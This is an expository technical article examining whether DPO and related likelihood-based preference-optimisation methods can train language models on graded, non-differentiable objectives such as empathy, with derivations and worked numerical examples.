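# Can DPO and other likelihood-based preference methods train for graded objectives such as empathy?

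## The claim, and how DPO works

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains language models on judgements about pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, a label marks the better one, and training adjusts the model to make those labels as probable as possible. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF, the older technique, first trains a separate model to score responses, then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO needs neither the scoring model nor new text from the language model during training, and it soon became popular. But many of the qualities developers want from a model are matters of degree, such as how plainly it writes, how cautious it is and how much empathy it shows. People disagree about whether a method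 built on better-or-worse labels can train for these qualities.

In *Unified Preference Optimization*, Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2024), three researchers at Pinterest, write that methods that optimise for preferences by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) cannot maximise "arbitrary non-differentiable or non-binary objectives (e.g., empathy) without additional data". MLE chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable. The claim about non-differentiable objectives, the claim about non-binary objectives, and the condition "without additional data", which applies to both, each need a separate test.

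One concerns differentiability. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which requires calculating how a small change in each parameter would change the score. A reading-grade formula or a person's rating applies to finished text, which is a string of discrete words, so the score can't be differentiated with respect to the parameters. According to the sentence, MLE methods cannot optimize this kind of score.

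A graded objective places responses on a scale, where one can be slightly or much warmer than another, while a binary objective only sorts them into good and bad, or better and worse. Handling graded objectives is a separate problem from handling non-differentiable scores, and a method could in principle do either without the other.

The qualifier "without additional data" limits both of these claims. It leaves open the possibility that more data would solve the problem, so the scope of the claims depends on what counts as additional data. New labels, numerical ratings and details about the labellers presumably count. Scores on responses the model has just written are a less obvious case.

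The wording has also changed between versions. The 2024 abstract of *Unified Preference Optimization* had "non-differentiable and non-binary", while the body of the paper has "or" in place of "and". Badrinath, Agarwal and Xu (2025) rewrote the abstract for the version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, and now write that DPO "compromises on the ability to easily tune" a model towards "auxiliary, non-preferential objectives". The new terms describe goals that the designer sets and that the recorded preferences may not contain, rather than the mathematical form of a score. They argue that people may not have labelled enough examples of the designer's goal, that users may not share it, and that binary pairs may not capture it at a tolerable cost. The newer abstract is easier to defend, because making tuning harder is a much weaker charge than ruling it out, but the original sentence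 is still in the paper's discussion of related work.

### How RLHF uses preferences

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, which researchers call a policy and write $\pi(y \mid x)$.

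Developers usually pretrain a policy on a large body of text, then use supervised fine-tuning to teach it to imitate good example responses for the task by predicting them token by token. They keep a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, as a baseline for later training.

To get beyond imitation, developers have the fine-tuned model write two responses to each prompt and ask people which is better. Rafailov and colleagues point out that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations. Each judgment yields a preference pair of a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$.

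Turning choices into numbers takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of choosing one response over another is the logistic function $\sigma$ of the difference in reward:

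$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better response a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. The probability depends only on this difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes nothing. The derivation of DPO relies on this property. The model also doesn't allow annotators to decline to choose, because the probabilities of the two choices must sum to one. But Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *DPO Unchained* that some pairs may be incomparable to the person judging them.

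RLHF estimates the hidden reward with a neural network $r_\phi$, the reward model, which is often the fine-tuned model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Its training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where the average runs over the preference pairs. This is maximum likelihood estimation: the loss is the average negative log probability of the labels under the Bradley-Terry model.

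The reward model then guides the policy, which has to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

averaged over prompts. The first term is the expected reward of responses that the policy itself writes. The second is a penalty for drifting. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence is the average, over those same responses, of the logarithm of $\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part, and $\beta$ sets how much the drift costs. Without the penalty the policy could wander into text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

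Rafailov and colleagues call this objective "not differentiable" because language generation is discrete. The policy has to generate specific tokens before the reward model can score them. The standard solution is a reinforcement-learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works, but it takes a lot of compute because the model has to produce text throughout training, and it can be unstable.

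### Deriving the DPO loss

DPO starts from the same objective and removes the sampling by algebra. Fix a prompt and take any reward function $r$. The quantity to maximise is

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Now define a new policy by taking the reference policy and giving each response a weight, $w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, which grows with its reward:

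$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} w(x,y')\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)$$

The term $Z(x)$, the partition function, is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Rewriting the reward in terms of $\pi_r$ turns the quantity to maximise into

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_r(y \mid x)\big]$$

The first part does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is $\pi_r$.

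Suppose there are only three possible responses, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy gives them 0.353, 0.274 and 0.373, so the best response is now the most likely, but the other two keep substantial probability. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best response gets more than 99.9% of the probability. The formula can use graded rewards, and the size of the gaps between them affects the resulting probabilities.

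Outside toy cases, computing $Z(x)$ is hopeless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. The trick in DPO is to use the formula backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Here the awkward term depends on the prompt alone. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so when this expression goes into the Bradley-Terry model and one reward comes off the other, the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

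$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_r(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

What remains is the probability of a human choice in terms of two policies, and a computer can evaluate both of them on any given response. The last step is to put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi_r$ and to take the average negative log probability of the labels. Write $\rho(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ for the log ratio of a response. Since $-\log \sigma(z)$ equals $\log(1 + e^{-z})$, the loss is

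$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\Big(1 + e^{-\beta\,(\rho(y_w) - \rho(y_l))}\Big)\Big]$$

This is a logistic loss, the kind used to fit a yes-or-no classifier, and gradient descent minimises it on a fixed list of pairs. The KL penalty no longer appears as a separate term. It is now implicit in $\beta$ and in the reference policy in the log ratios, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also notes.

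The quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is called the implicit reward because it plays the part that the reward played before. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, it can represent any reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model, up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. This counts against a crude reading of the claim about graded objectives, because the reward that a DPO-trained policy encodes is a real number even though each label is binary, and nothing in its form makes it coarser than a reward model's output. It is harder to say whether binary labels are enough to determine the right number.

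### One pair through the loss

For example, a user writes that his father died last week and that he can't concentrate at work. The chosen reply acknowledges the loss and asks how he has been getting through the days. The rejected reply lists five productivity tips. In this example, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the log probabilities after some training are as follows (the numbers are invented).

| | Chosen reply | Rejected reply |
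|---|---|---|
| Log probability under the reference policy | −42 | −38 |
| Log probability under the policy in training | −40 | −43 |
| Difference (log ratio) | +2 | −5 |
| Implicit reward (log ratio × 0.1) | +0.2 | −0.5 |

When training began, the policy was a copy of the reference policy. Both log ratios were zero, so the predicted chance of the correct label was 50% and the loss was $\log 2$, or 0.693. Now the implicit rewards differ by 0.7, so the predicted chance is $\sigma(0.7) = 0.668$ and the loss has fallen to 0.403.

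The next update raises the log probability of the chosen reply and lowers that of the rejected one. Its strength is $\beta$ times the probability that the policy gives to the wrong label, or $0.1 \times 0.332 \approx 0.033$, down from 0.05 at the start. If the rejected reply led by 0.5 instead, the strength would be 0.062. The update is therefore stronger for pairs that the policy ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting important, since a naive version without it can make the language model degenerate.

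The loss depends only on the gap between the two replies' log ratios. If both replies had lost probability, with log ratios of −2 and −9, the loss would still be 0.403, even though the policy would now be less likely than before to write the reply the annotator preferred. The loss also has no term for how much better the chosen reply is. An annotator who finds the productivity tips a little cold gives the same label as one who finds them appalling, so the loss is the same in both cases.

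### Two relatives: KTO and IPO

Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) does away with pairs. In the method that Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) set out in *KTO*, each training example is a single response with the label "desirable" or "undesirable". The name refers to prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. KTO takes the log ratio of a response, $r_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and compares it with a reference point $z_0$, a rough estimate of how far the policy as a whole has drifted. The value of the response is then

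$$v = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if undesirable}\end{cases}$$

and the loss is the shortfall of $v$ from its maximum. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ let a developer count good and bad examples differently. With both weights at 1, $\beta$ at 0.1 and a drift estimate of 1, the chosen reply in the table would contribute a loss of 0.475 and the rejected reply 0.354, each without reference to the other.

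In the KTO paper's tests, KTO matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. The paper also suggests a simple way to use ratings, which is to label everything above some threshold as desirable and everything below it as undesirable, and to give extreme ratings more weight. The label is binary, but the weights can reflect the grade. The paper leaves the design of losses built directly on scores to later work.

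The KTO paper describes its method as maximising the utility of responses "instead of maximizing the log-likelihood of preferences". Strictly speaking, then, KTO is not an MLE method, although Badrinath and colleagues group it with DPO as one. In practice, the phrase "methods that optimise by MLE" means something like "DPO and its relatives".

Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps the pairs and changes the loss. Write $h$ for the log ratio of the chosen response minus the log ratio of the rejected one. The DPO loss goes on falling as $h$ grows, if ever more slowly, so when every label points the same way the policy has a reason to keep moving away from the reference policy. IPO sets a target and penalises the squared distance from it:

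$$\left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5. The pair in the table has $h = 7$, so its loss is 4, and the next update would narrow the gap, whereas DPO would widen it.

Zhou and colleagues argue that DPO-style training depends very little on the Bradley-Terry model. In their mathematical framework, any valid combination of loss and reward formula is compatible with any model of human choice the framework covers, including models in which people may abstain. If they are right, Bradley-Terry's flaws as a description of human psychology are not enough by themselves to discredit DPO-style training.

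### What separates DPO from RLHF

Maximum likelihood as such can't be the obstacle, though the sentence about empathy blames it. RLHF's reward model is also trained by maximum likelihood, as Badrinath and colleagues say in their introduction, and its loss has the same form as the DPO loss, with $r_\phi$ in place of the implicit reward. The remedy they propose adds another likelihood term that weights each response according to its score.

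RLHF and DPO differ in what developers fit to the preference data. In RLHF they fit a reward model and then use it to train the policy, whereas in DPO, as *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) explains, they train the policy on the data directly. This difference should matter little for graded objectives, since DPO's implicit reward can be as finely graded as any reward model's output.

The larger difference is that RLHF scores new responses during training and standard DPO does not. In RLHF, the policy keeps generating responses, and each one gets a numerical score. The score usually comes from a reward model, but the algorithm uses only the number, so a developer can mix in a reading-grade formula, a toxicity classifier or a person's rating. Standard DPO's loss uses a fixed list of labeled pairs, so a scorer can affect training only through that list, before training starts.

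A graded score can determine the labels that DPO trains on. In one experiment, Rafailov and colleagues used the probabilities from a film-review sentiment classifier to label the chosen response in each pair, then trained on those labels with DPO unchanged. However, this labelling is new, so it arguably counts as "additional data" in the sense of the original claim.

In RLHF, too, a developer who adds a scorer adds information that the preference pairs lacked. This is easy to overlook when a formula produces the scores at almost no cost. Badrinath and colleagues use reading level as an example in their introduction, and say that DPO cannot control it precisely "without costly human labeling procedures". But a program that computes reading grades could label the pairs for free, so the cost of human labels is a weak argument against DPO in this case, though a stronger one for qualities that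 no formula can score.

### Why empathy is a hard case

Empathy is such a case. *Unified Preference Optimization* mentions it only once in the main text, in brackets, and doesn't explain the choice. The paper's experiments score reading level and several kinds of unsafe content. Empathy is still a good example because it fits the setup poorly in several ways.

Empathy comes in degrees. "Sorry to hear that" shows some empathy, and a reply that picks up what the bereaved man said about work shows more. Researchers generally measure it on scales with several points. More is not always better, because past some point a reply becomes cloying or starts telling the user what they feel. A label that marks one of two replies as better gives their order, but not how far apart they are or when more empathy stops being better.

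Empathy also depends on the person addressed. One grieving user might want to talk about his father, while another wants productivity tips because work is the only part of the week that feels normal. The reward in the Bradley-Terry model is a function of the prompt and the response, $r(x,y)$. Unless the prompt contains information about the user, the model assigns a response the same reward for both users, and training on their pooled choices fits a compromise between their preferences. A reading-grade formula avoids this problem because it needs only the text.

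Empathy may also show only over several turns. A prompt can include the whole conversation so far, so annotators can judge a reply in light of what came before it, but they can't see what would come after. In the Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset, which Rafailov and colleagues used for their dialogue experiments, each of 170,000 transcripts ends with a pair of responses and a label for the one the annotator preferred. If one reply is better because it would have led the user to say, two messages later, what was really troubling him, the annotator has to guess that, and the dataset doesn't record whether the guess was right.

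## Theory on whether the objective must be differentiable

Gradient descent can raise a policy's average score even when the score has no derivative with respect to the model's parameters, as with a reading-grade formula or a person's opinion of a condolence message. The average depends on each response's score and on the probability that the policy writes that response. Training changes only the probabilities, which are differentiable because they come from a neural network, so the scores can stay fixed numbers.

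### The policy gradient

Write $R(y)$ for the score of a response and $J$ for the expected score, leaving out the prompt to keep the notation short:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)$$

The parameters $\theta$ appear in $\pi_\theta(y)$ but not in $R(y)$, so the score is a constant factor when we differentiate:

$$\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla \pi_\theta(y)$$

This sum runs over every possible response, which is far too many. But the derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla \log \pi_\theta = \nabla \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, so we can replace $\nabla \pi_\theta$ with $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$:

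$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

The result is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, so sampling can estimate it. The algorithm generates some responses, gets a score for each from the scorer, and raises the log probability of each response in proportion to its score. Ronald Williams published this algorithm, REINFORCE, in 1992, and PPO descends from it.

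The penalty for drifting from the reference policy works the same way. The algorithm subtracts $\beta$ times the log ratio from each sample's score. The log ratio depends on $\theta$, but the extra term this produces averages to zero because probabilities sum to one.

Rafailov and colleagues were right that a score can't be backpropagated through sampled words, because picking a word is a discrete choice. But the expected score is a smooth function of the model's parameters, and the policy gradient is its exact derivative. RLHF doesn't use the derivatives of its reward model, even though the reward model is a neural network and has them.

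### A worked example: reading level

Badrinath and colleagues wanted text that younger pupils could read. They used a Python library to estimate the school grade $g$ that a response demands, and set the reward to

$$R = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{9 - g}{5},\, 0\right),\, 1\right)$$

The reward is 1 at grade 4 and below, falls linearly to 0 at grade 9, and stays at 0 above that. Suppose a policy can produce only three responses to some prompt, at grades 5, 7 and 10, with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. Its expected reward is $0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.28$.

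| | Grade 5 | Grade 7 | Grade 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Gradient on the logit | +0.104 | +0.036 | −0.140 |
| Probability after one step of size 1 | 0.229 | 0.321 | 0.449 |

A logit is the raw number a network outputs for each option before a softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities. For a choice between fixed options, the policy gradient on an option's logit is the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. For the grade-5 response, that is $0.2 \times (0.8 - 0.28) = 0.104$.

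One step raises the expected reward from 0.28 to 0.312. The grade-7 response gains probability because its reward of 0.4 is above the current average, and it will start to lose probability once the average passes 0.4. The update does not use the derivative of the reward function. That derivative is zero at grade 10, yet the grade-10 response gets the largest push of the three.

A real policy has too many possible responses to list, so the algorithm estimates the update from samples. In this example, half of the samples would be grade-10 text with a reward of zero, and they would produce no update. The usual fix is to subtract a baseline, typically an estimate of the average reward, from every reward. This leaves the average update unchanged, but a grade-10 sample now has a reward of −0.28, so its update makes such text less likely.

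Without a derivative, the algorithm gets only the scorer's single number for the whole response, which doesn't show which of a hundred words made the text hard to read. The algorithm has to estimate that by averaging over many samples.

### Early training on text metrics

Researchers were training text generators on non-differentiable metrics years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained on BLEU and ROUGE, which count the short word sequences an output shares with a human reference text. They chose REINFORCE because it doesn't need a differentiable metric. It never converged from a random starting policy, since random choices among some 10,000 words had little chance of success. So they started with a model trained by maximum likelihood, applied REINFORCE to the last two or three words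 of each sentence, and gradually extended it to the whole sentence. The ROUGE score for news headlines rose from 13.0 to 16.2, and the BLEU score for German-English translation from 17.7 to 20.7. They also tried making generation itself differentiable by feeding the network a weighted blend of its likeliest next words, but kept the word-by-word likelihood loss. This did no better than ordinary likelihood training on any of the three tasks. Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016), in *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, used the score of the model's own most likely caption as the baseline for REINFORCE, and raised the best result on the captioning metric CIDEr from 104.9 to 114.7. *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) still used the technique as a point of reference.

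The early work also found a problem that making the score differentiable wouldn't have solved. Paulus and colleagues warned in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (2017) that a model can raise its ROUGE score without writing more readable summaries. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) reports their human readability ratings, which averaged 4.18 for pure reinforcement learning, 6.76 for pure likelihood training and 7.04 for a weighted mix of the two losses. The optimiser could handle a non-differentiable score, but the score left out part of what readers wanted.

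### DPO does not differentiate the objective either

Nobody can differentiate an annotator. If DPO needed a differentiable objective, it couldn't learn from human preferences, which is what Rafailov and colleagues designed it for. The gradient of its loss for one pair, in the notation of the previous section, is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(\beta\rho(y_l) - \beta\rho(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l)\big]$$

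DPO needs derivatives only of the policy's log probabilities. It uses the annotator's judgement only to label one response $y_w$, and a reading formula can supply that label instead. In the example, ranking the responses from lowest to highest grade gives DPO three ordered pairs: 5 over 7, 5 over 10, and 7 over 10.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, prove a result that brings the two methods closer together. Let $\mu$ be the distribution that the responses in the pairs came from, and let $s(y)$ be the probability that $y$ beats another response drawn from $\mu$, minus one half. The DPO loss, averaged over all such pairs, has the same gradient as

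$$-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu}\big[s(y)\,\log \pi_\theta(y)\big] + \text{a regulariser that contains no labels}$$

Apart from the sign and the factor $\beta$, the gradient of the first term is an average of $s(y)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y)$. This is the policy gradient with a win rate in place of the reward and with samples drawn from $\mu$ instead of the current policy.

In the reading example, the scores $s$ are 0.4, 0.15 and −0.25 if the pairs come from the policy itself. At the start of training the regulariser is at its minimum, so its gradient is zero and the first DPO update moves the logits in proportion to 0.08, 0.045 and −0.125. The policy gradient gave 0.104, 0.036 and −0.140. The numbers differ because a win rate keeps the order of the rewards but loses their spacing. The signs all agree, so DPO's first step already moves the policy towards simpler text.

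DPO trains for reading level only if somebody labels the pairs by reading level. In the conversation data that Badrinath and colleagues used, the response people had chosen was less readable than the rejected one in 54.1% of pairs. Training on those labels gives DPO no push toward a lower reading grade and, if anything, a slight push toward a higher one. This is because of what the annotators were judging, and the labels would favor the same responses if reading level were differentiable.

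### Four ways to use a black-box score

A black-box scorer returns a number without showing how it was computed. There are at least four ways to train a model on such a scorer without differentiating it.

| Method | What it needs | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | New samples from the current policy, and a scorer that can keep up with training | Old samples, once the policy has moved on |
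| Ranking into pairs | Two or more scored responses to each prompt | The size of every gap, and all ties |
| Regression on score differences | Two scored responses to each prompt, and their probabilities under the previous policy | The absolute level of the scores |
| Score-weighted likelihood | One scored response to each prompt, and an estimate of the typical score | Any direct push against bad responses |

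The policy gradient uses the full score, but most of its compute goes to generating responses. This compute is Badrinath and colleagues' practical objection to reinforcement learning. They estimated that a 13-billion-parameter model on eight A100 GPUs would need about 26 days to generate the samples for 15,000 training steps of 32 responses each, so they left on-policy methods out of their experiments. The estimate is for their own hardware and software, and they accept that optimisations exist.

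Ranking turns the scores into data for the ordinary DPO loss. The responses can come from an existing dataset or from the model. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) sampled 25 responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and kept the top and bottom ones as the chosen and rejected responses. Because only the order matters, a designer could square the reading reward or take its square root and get the same pairs. Responses at grades 10 and 12 both have a reward of 0, so they can't form a pair.

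Regression keeps the gaps. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, start from the same formula for the optimal policy as DPO, and also subtract one response from the other to remove the partition function. But where DPO then fits a label, their method fits the difference in score. For two responses $y$ and $y'$ it minimises

$$\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\big[\rho_t(y) - \rho_t(y')\big] - \big[R(y) - R(y')\big]\right)^2$$

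where $\rho_t$ is the log ratio to the policy from the previous round and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. IPO also uses a squared distance, but it gives every pair the same target. Here, with $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.8 for the pair at grades 5 and 10, and 0.4 for each of the other two pairs. A policy that hits all three targets gives the responses probabilities of 0.320, 0.321 and 0.359, and its expected reward is 0.384. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, which is harmless because the optimal policy doesn't depend on the absolute level either.

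Gao and colleagues also ran DPO and one round of REBEL on the same pairs, the best and worst of five responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, as scored by a reward model. DPO used only the order of the two responses, while REBEL also used the gap between their scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 44.9% with DPO and to 48.3% with REBEL. The gap helped, but order alone gave most of the gain. The scorer was a neural network, so this doesn't directly test a reading formula, but both methods used only the network's scores, not its gradients.

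Weighting the likelihood is the route that Badrinath and colleagues take for their auxiliary objectives. A small extra network estimates the typical score $V(x)$ for a prompt, and the difference $A = R - V$, called the advantage, says how much better than usual a response is. The method then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[e^{\alpha A/\beta}\,\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

over responses already in the dataset, where $\alpha$ sets the influence of the score. This is imitation with unequal weights, and it needs neither pairs nor new samples. It is also maximum likelihood training on a non-differentiable, non-binary score, so it is a counterexample to the claim if "methods that optimise by MLE" means all of them.

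With $V = 0.28$ and $\alpha/\beta = 1$, the weights in the reading example are 1.68, 1.13 and 0.76. If the dataset contains the three responses as often as the policy writes them, the best fit is REBEL's target distribution. But every weight is positive, so the method trains the policy to imitate even the grade-10 response, whose probability falls in this case only because the other two have larger weights. The result therefore depends heavily on the mix of responses in the dataset. If nine in ten were at grade 10 and the rest were split evenly between the other two grades, this term on its own would, with the same weights, raise the probability of grade-10 text from 50% to 83%.

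### A scorer and something to score

All four methods need responses and a scorer to rate them. Reinforcement learning can generate its own responses, but Swamy and colleagues explain why this doesn't remove the need for extra data when the scorer is a reward model trained on the original pairs. By the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, processing data can lose information about its source but can't add any. The reward model's score for a new response is a guess based on the original labels, so scoring more responses adds no new information about human preferences.

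They also prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy under idealised conditions. The reward model and the policy must be able to represent the same set of reward functions, the optimisation must be exact, and the model must be able to represent the best policies. In their experiments, training on new samples still beat training on the fixed pairs, so these conditions don't describe practice well. They favour the explanation that learning to judge responses well is easier than learning to write good ones, which doesn't depend on whether the objective is differentiable.

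A reading formula isn't derived from the preference pairs, so it adds information to RLHF as much as to DPO, and so does a person who rates replies for empathy. Both methods can train for a quality that the original labels don't reflect, but only with such a scorer, so the condition "without additional data" doesn't separate likelihood methods from reinforcement learning.

When people do the scoring, likelihood methods can be more practical than policy gradients. The training run of 15,000 steps and 32 responses per step would need 480,000 ratings, with training paused until each batch of ratings arrived. At a minute per rating, that is 8,000 hours of work. Ranking and weighting can use a smaller set of ratings collected before training. To use a policy gradient at this scale, a developer would have to train a reward model to imitate the raters, and the policy would then learn that model's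 errors about empathy.

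## Theory on what binary comparisons leave out

A preference label doesn't record how much better the chosen reply is, yet RLHF and DPO learn numerical rewards from such labels. Both use the Bradley-Terry model, which infers the size of the reward gap between two replies from how consistently people prefer one to the other. The inferred gap is large if 99 people in 100 prefer the same reply and small if only 60 do.

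### Hard and soft labels

To turn a choice rate $p$ into a gap in reward, invert the logistic function:

$$r(y_1) - r(y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A rate of 59.9% implies a gap of 0.4, and a rate of 99% implies a gap of 4.6.

A developer who knew the rate for a pair could train on it directly. A label that records the rate, such as 0.599, is a soft label. The usual label is hard, and gives the chosen reply a 1 whatever the rate. Write $m$ for the margin, which is the chosen reply's implicit reward minus the rejected reply's. For a label $q$, the DPO loss and its derivative are

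$$\ell(m) = -q\log\sigma(m) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-m), \qquad \ell'(m) = \sigma(m) - q$$

With a soft label of 0.599, the derivative of the loss is zero at a margin of 0.4, so the loss is lowest when the margin is the right size. With a hard label, the derivative is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is negative at every finite margin, so the loss keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.513 at 0.4 to 0.127 at 2 and 0.007 at 5. A policy flexible enough to fit the pair exactly will keep making the rejected reply less likely relative to the chosen one, even though four in ten people would have preferred the rejected reply.

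Raising $\beta$ doesn't fix this, because it only changes how far the log ratios must move to reach a given margin. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) credits the IPO paper, among others, with showing that DPO can degenerate at any $\beta$ when the labels contain no noise. IPO's fixed target stops the margin from growing without limit, but the target is an implicit reward margin of 0.5 for every pair, whether the true gap is 0.4 or 4.

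Hard labels would be enough if each pair had many of them. If 1,000 people judged the same pair and 599 chose the first reply, the average loss over their hard labels would equal the soft-label loss, and the best margin would again be 0.4. But real datasets typically have only one comparison per pair, as Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*. Even 100 labels per pair would give only a rough estimate of the gap. If 60 of 100 people chose the first reply, the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about 0 to 0.8.

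In practice, a neural network pools some information across pairs. Suppose thousands of pairs in a dataset each have one reply that is slightly warmer than the other, and annotators choose the warmer one 60% of the time. A network that treats these pairs alike will learn a margin near 0.4, even though each pair has only one hard label. How well this works depends on which pairs the network treats as alike, and with enough training it may memorise the individual labels instead.

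Hard labels distort nearly tied pairs the most. Nath and colleagues found that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of pairs in UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset annotated by language models. A hard label on such a pair is arbitrary, but at the start of training it counts as much as any other label.

### The same choice rate can mean different gaps

Even with an exact choice rate, we can calculate the gap between two responses only if we know the curve that relates choice rates to gaps. The logistic curve is an assumption, and *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) drops it by treating the curve as unknown. If the noise in people's judgements followed a normal distribution instead, the order of the responses would stay the same but the spacing would change. A choice rate of 99% implies a gap about 11.5 times as large as a rate of 59.9% does on the logistic curve,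 but only about 9.3 times as large on the normal curve.

A more serious problem is that the amount of noise can differ between prompts. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives each prompt its own noise scale $s(x)$, so that the choice probability becomes

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)}{s(x)}\right)$$

Multiplying the rewards and the noise scale for one prompt by the same number leaves every choice rate unchanged, so a rate of 59.9% could come from a reward gap of 0.4 with a noise scale of 1, or a gap of 4 with a noise scale of 10. People might be very unsure which of two condolence messages is kinder and still think the difference matters a lot.

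The reverse can also happen. Whitfill and Slocum compare two pairs in which nearly everyone prefers the better response. The worse response has an obvious spelling mistake in one pair and dangerous medical advice in the other. The choice rates are almost identical, so Bradley-Terry gives the two improvements the same size.

### An impossibility theorem for ordinal data

These sizes matter when a developer has to trade one prompt off against another. In Whitfill and Slocum's example, two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a critical error on a medical prompt, which is worth 100 units, while model B does better by 0.2 units on each of the other two prompts. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, but model A is better by 99.6 units overall.

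Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on ordinal labels can always select the model its developer would most prefer from the feasible ones. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with each model giving the better answer to a different prompt. Two developers can agree on which answer is better for each prompt but disagree about which prompt matters more. They would label every pair of responses identically, so the algorithm would return the same model to both. That model would be the wrong choice for one of them, and more labels of the same kind wouldn't help.

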